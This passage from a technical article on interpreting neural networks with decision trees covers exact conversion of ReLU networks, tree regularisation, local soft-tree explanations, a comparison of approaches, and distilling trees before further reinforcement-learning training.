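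Mouton and Davel call their trees approximations and cite the similar accuracies as evidence that the trees closely mimic the network. Fidelity would be better evidence, as it was for hardened trees. In one of their examples, from a narrower network, four oddly written 5s had the same on-off pattern as 3,221 images of 3s. The network classified all its training images correctly, so it must have separated the 5s from the 3s by how strongly the units were on. The tree receives only the on-off pattern, so for the four 5s, the images that most needed explaining, it misrepresents the network by calling them 3s.

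### Exact conversion

Another way to avoid an unfaithful tree is to convert the network into a tree that computes the same function. This is possible for ReLU networks because they apply the same linear formula to all inputs that turn on the same units. The tree tests the units one by one to find which are on, then applies the formula for that combination.

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

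h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), z = h₁ − h₂ − 0.2,

which answers "yes" if z is above zero. The tree first tests whether x₁ + x₂ > 1, which decides whether h₁ is on. It then tests whether x₁ > x₂, which does the same for h₂. This leaves four cases.

| h₁ | h₂ | z | The answer is "yes" if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | −0.2 | never |
| On | Off | x₁ + x₂ − 1.2 | x₁ + x₂ > 1.2 |
| Off | On | x₂ − x₁ − 0.2 | never, because x₁ > x₂ here |
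| On | On | 2x₂ − 1.2 | x₂ > 0.6 |

The tree gives the same answer as the network for every possible input. If z fed into a further layer instead, the last column would show the tests for whether that layer's unit is on. That unit would have a different test in each branch, which is why the tree grows so quickly.

*Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every feedforward ReLU network has an equivalent tree, but notes that finding and storing all the regions, each with its own linear formula, is a challenge. The algorithm in *Towards Interpretable ANNs* (2020) gives each hidden unit its own level in the tree, so n units can lead to 2ⁿ leaves. The number of leaves can be huge even after excluding those that no input can reach. *Uncertainty Quantification for Sparse Deep Learning* (2020) cites a lower bound showing that a network with only two inputs and three layers of ten units can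 have more than 34,000 regions.

Lee and Jaakkola (2019), in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, use the same fact in the other direction to show that M units are enough to represent an oblique tree with 2ᴹ leaves, because the branches share their weights. A network can therefore store a tree very compactly, and converting it back into a tree loses that compactness.

A single path is no easier to read. In Mouton and Davel's ten-layer network, a path through the exact tree would contain up to 1,000 tests, one for each hidden unit. Each test uses a weighted sum of 784 pixels, so the path would contain up to 784,000 weights, more than four times the roughly 169,000 in the whole network. A reader would still have to interpret each test.

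Exact trees are more useful for small networks and for proofs. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) converts policy networks into such trees. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) does the same for controllers and notes that each node of the tree needs only one weighting of the inputs, whereas a network's formulas grow more complex with every layer. If the network has a few inputs and perhaps a dozen units, an engineer may be able to check every leaf.

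### Training a network to be easy to imitate

Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, argue that distillation starts too late. Ordinary training gives a network no reason to learn a function that a small tree can describe, so a small tree has to oversimplify it. But many different networks can be about equally accurate, and some of them are easier to imitate. Tree regularisation steers training towards these by minimising

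prediction loss + λ · Ψ(θ),

where θ stands for the network's weights, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and Ψ measures how many splits an average input passes through in a tree fitted to the network's outputs.

Fitting a tree provides no useful gradient, for the same reason that hard splits don't. A second, small network therefore learns to estimate Ψ from the first network's weights, and gradient descent uses the gradient of this estimate.

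Wu and colleagues applied the method to speech recognition and to treatment data for patients with sepsis and HIV. They report that it gave better combinations of high accuracy and small trees than penalties on the size of the weights. Trees trained alone were noticeably less accurate than the regularised networks, so the networks were doing something the standalone trees didn't, and a distilled tree may not capture it. The penalty makes high fidelity easier to reach but doesn't guarantee it.

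When no single small tree is good enough for a task, Wu and colleagues divide the inputs into regions that an expert already uses, such as surgical and non-surgical patients in intensive care, and encourage the network to behave like a separate small tree in each. A doctor would know which tree applies to which patient. The method requires training or retraining the network, so it can't explain a decision that an existing network has already made.

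### A tree around one input

A small tree may describe a network well near one input even if it can't describe the whole network. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) works on this principle, usually with a weighted sum of the variables instead of a tree. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, use a soft tree:

1. Make many slightly altered copies of the input and run the network on them.
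2. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
3. Fit an ordinary decision tree to the network's outputs.
4. Turn the tree into a soft tree and adjust its splits and leaves by gradient descent, so that it matches the network more closely.
5. Read off the rules, or a list of how important each variable is.

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos instead measure fidelity with R², which is 1 if the tree reproduces the network's outputs on the altered copies perfectly and 0 if it does no better than always predicting the average output. An R² of 0.95 is not comparable with agreement on 95% of inputs. The table shows four of the eight datasets.

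| Dataset | Weighted sum, R² | Ordinary tree, R² | Soft tree, R² | Soft tree, stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 | 0.973 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 | 0.998 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 | 0.816 |
| Ames house prices | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 | 0.990 |

The soft tree had the highest R² on seven of the eight datasets. On Ames, the weighted sum was clearly better. On the digits, even the best method left more than 40% of the variation in the network's outputs unexplained.

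Stability measures how similar the lists of important variables are when the procedure runs again with new random copies. The lists are compared as vectors, and a score of 1 means they always point in the same direction. The soft tree's lowest score was 0.816, on the digits, where the weighted sum scored 0.980. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos suggest that such variation can increase the chance of finding the most faithful explanation. That would help only someone who ran the method many times and compared the results. An applicant who gets one explanation might have received different reasons from another run.

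They also write that soft boundaries don't obscure the path from root to leaf, which is doubtful. Their splits use the function tanh(γu) with γ = 1, where u is the variable minus the threshold, which is equivalent to a sigmoid gate σ(2u). If the variables range from 0 to 1, as in their description of the model, the gate starts out between 0.12 and 0.88, so each split sends at least 12% of the input's weight down the less favored branch. Training can sharpen the gate, but someone has to check whether it did. If it didn't, the path only approximates the soft tree, which itself approximates the network.

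### Choosing an approach

The approaches differ most in whether the tree makes the decision or describes it.

| Approach | What the tree is | What to check | Accuracy cost | Access needed | Suitable for an existing network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree layer | Part of the model | Path probability and the meaning of the splits | From none to several points | Control over design and training | Usually only with retraining |
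| Distilled tree in the network's place | The whole model | Accuracy, and path probability if the tree is soft | At least 2.45 points on digits, 14.9 on letters | The network's outputs | Yes, but it replaces the network |
| TREPAN | A description of the model | Fidelity, especially on errors and unusual inputs | None while the network stays in use | Outputs for chosen inputs | Yes |
| VIPER | A new policy, or a description of the old one | Reward, and fidelity if the network stays in use | None in three simple games | Outputs, values of actions and a simulator | Yes |
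| Trees from hidden layers | A description of the model or of one layer | Fidelity and the meaning of the units | None while the network stays in use | All activations | Yes |
| Exact conversion | The same function in another form | Size | None | All weights | Only if it is small and uses ReLUs |
| Tree regularisation | A description of a network trained to suit it | Fidelity after training | Depends on the strength of the penalty | Control over training | Only with retraining |
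| Local tree | A description of the model near one input | R² near that input, and stability | None while the network stays in use | Outputs for altered inputs | Yes |

For a new system on tabular data, a tree that makes the decisions itself is usually the better choice if it is accurate enough, because nobody has to show that it matches another model. If someone challenges a past decision by an existing network, a tree that describes the network is often all that is available. Whoever produces that tree should first check that it agrees with the network on the input in question, then change the variables on the path to see whether the network's output changes as the tree predicts. Agreement on that input is necessary but not enough, as the example with a and b shows.

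### Starting from a distilled tree

A distilled tree can also be a good starting point for gradient descent. Hirota and colleagues, who trained their best action-plan trees this way, also tested the method on policies that choose one action at a time (October 2026). They distilled a large policy network into a small tree with linear formulas at its leaves, converted it into a differentiable tree with the same splits and formulas, and trained it further by reinforcement learning. The table gives average rewards over three runs.

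| Policy | Lane keeping | Lunar lander | Lunar lander with wind and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large network (the teacher) | 191.4 | 292.4 | 269.6 |
| Distilled tree | 191.3 | 275.3 | 125.1 |
| Tree trained directly | 193.7 | 287.8 | 247.5 |
| Distilled tree, then trained further | 195.4 | 298.2 | 258.7 |

In the fourth environment, an inverted pendulum, all these policies earned the maximum reward of 1,000. Imitation alone worked well in the easy tasks but lost more than half of the teacher's reward in the windy one. Further training recovered most of that loss and produced the best tree in all three tasks in the table.

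Trees that are distilled and then trained further have only a small advantage over trees trained directly, and part of it may come from their size. In the windy task, they ended up with about 171 parameters on average, compared with 75 for the trees trained directly. The 11-point difference is also uncertain because each method had only three runs. The advantage over plain distillation is clearer. The further training also produces a tree that chooses the actions itself, so its paths no longer have to match how the teacher network reaches its decisions.

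Chen and colleagues' system, CoExplain, converts decision trees into networks and back. The user writes a tree, and the system builds a network with the same structure. Each test becomes a pair of units, and later layers combine them into paths. This conversion is exact with hard thresholds, but the system replaces them with sigmoids so that gradient descent can train the network. After training, the system distils the network into a new tree and shows it to the user. If training changed only the thresholds, the user could read them directly from the network's first layer. If it also changed the connections, the network may no longer correspond to any small tree. In that case, the displayed tree is again a description of the network whose fidelity has to be measured.
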